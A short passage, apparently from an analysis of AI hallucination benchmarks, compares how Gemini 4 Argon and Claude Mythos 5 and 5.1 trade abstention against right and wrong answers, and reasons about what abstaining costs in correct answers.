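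Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its share of right answers was at least ten percentage points lower than Gemini 4 Carbon's, while its share of wrong answers was at most about three points lower. Argon may be able to answer fewer of the questions, but one would also expect this pattern from a model that abstains very readily, even on questions it would probably get right.

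Two versions of Claude allow a closer comparison. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so right answers rose by about as much as wrong ones. If the two versions know roughly the same facts, the answers Mythos 5.1 gives where Mythos 5 abstained are right about half the time, and abstaining on those questions gives up about one right answer for each error it avoids.
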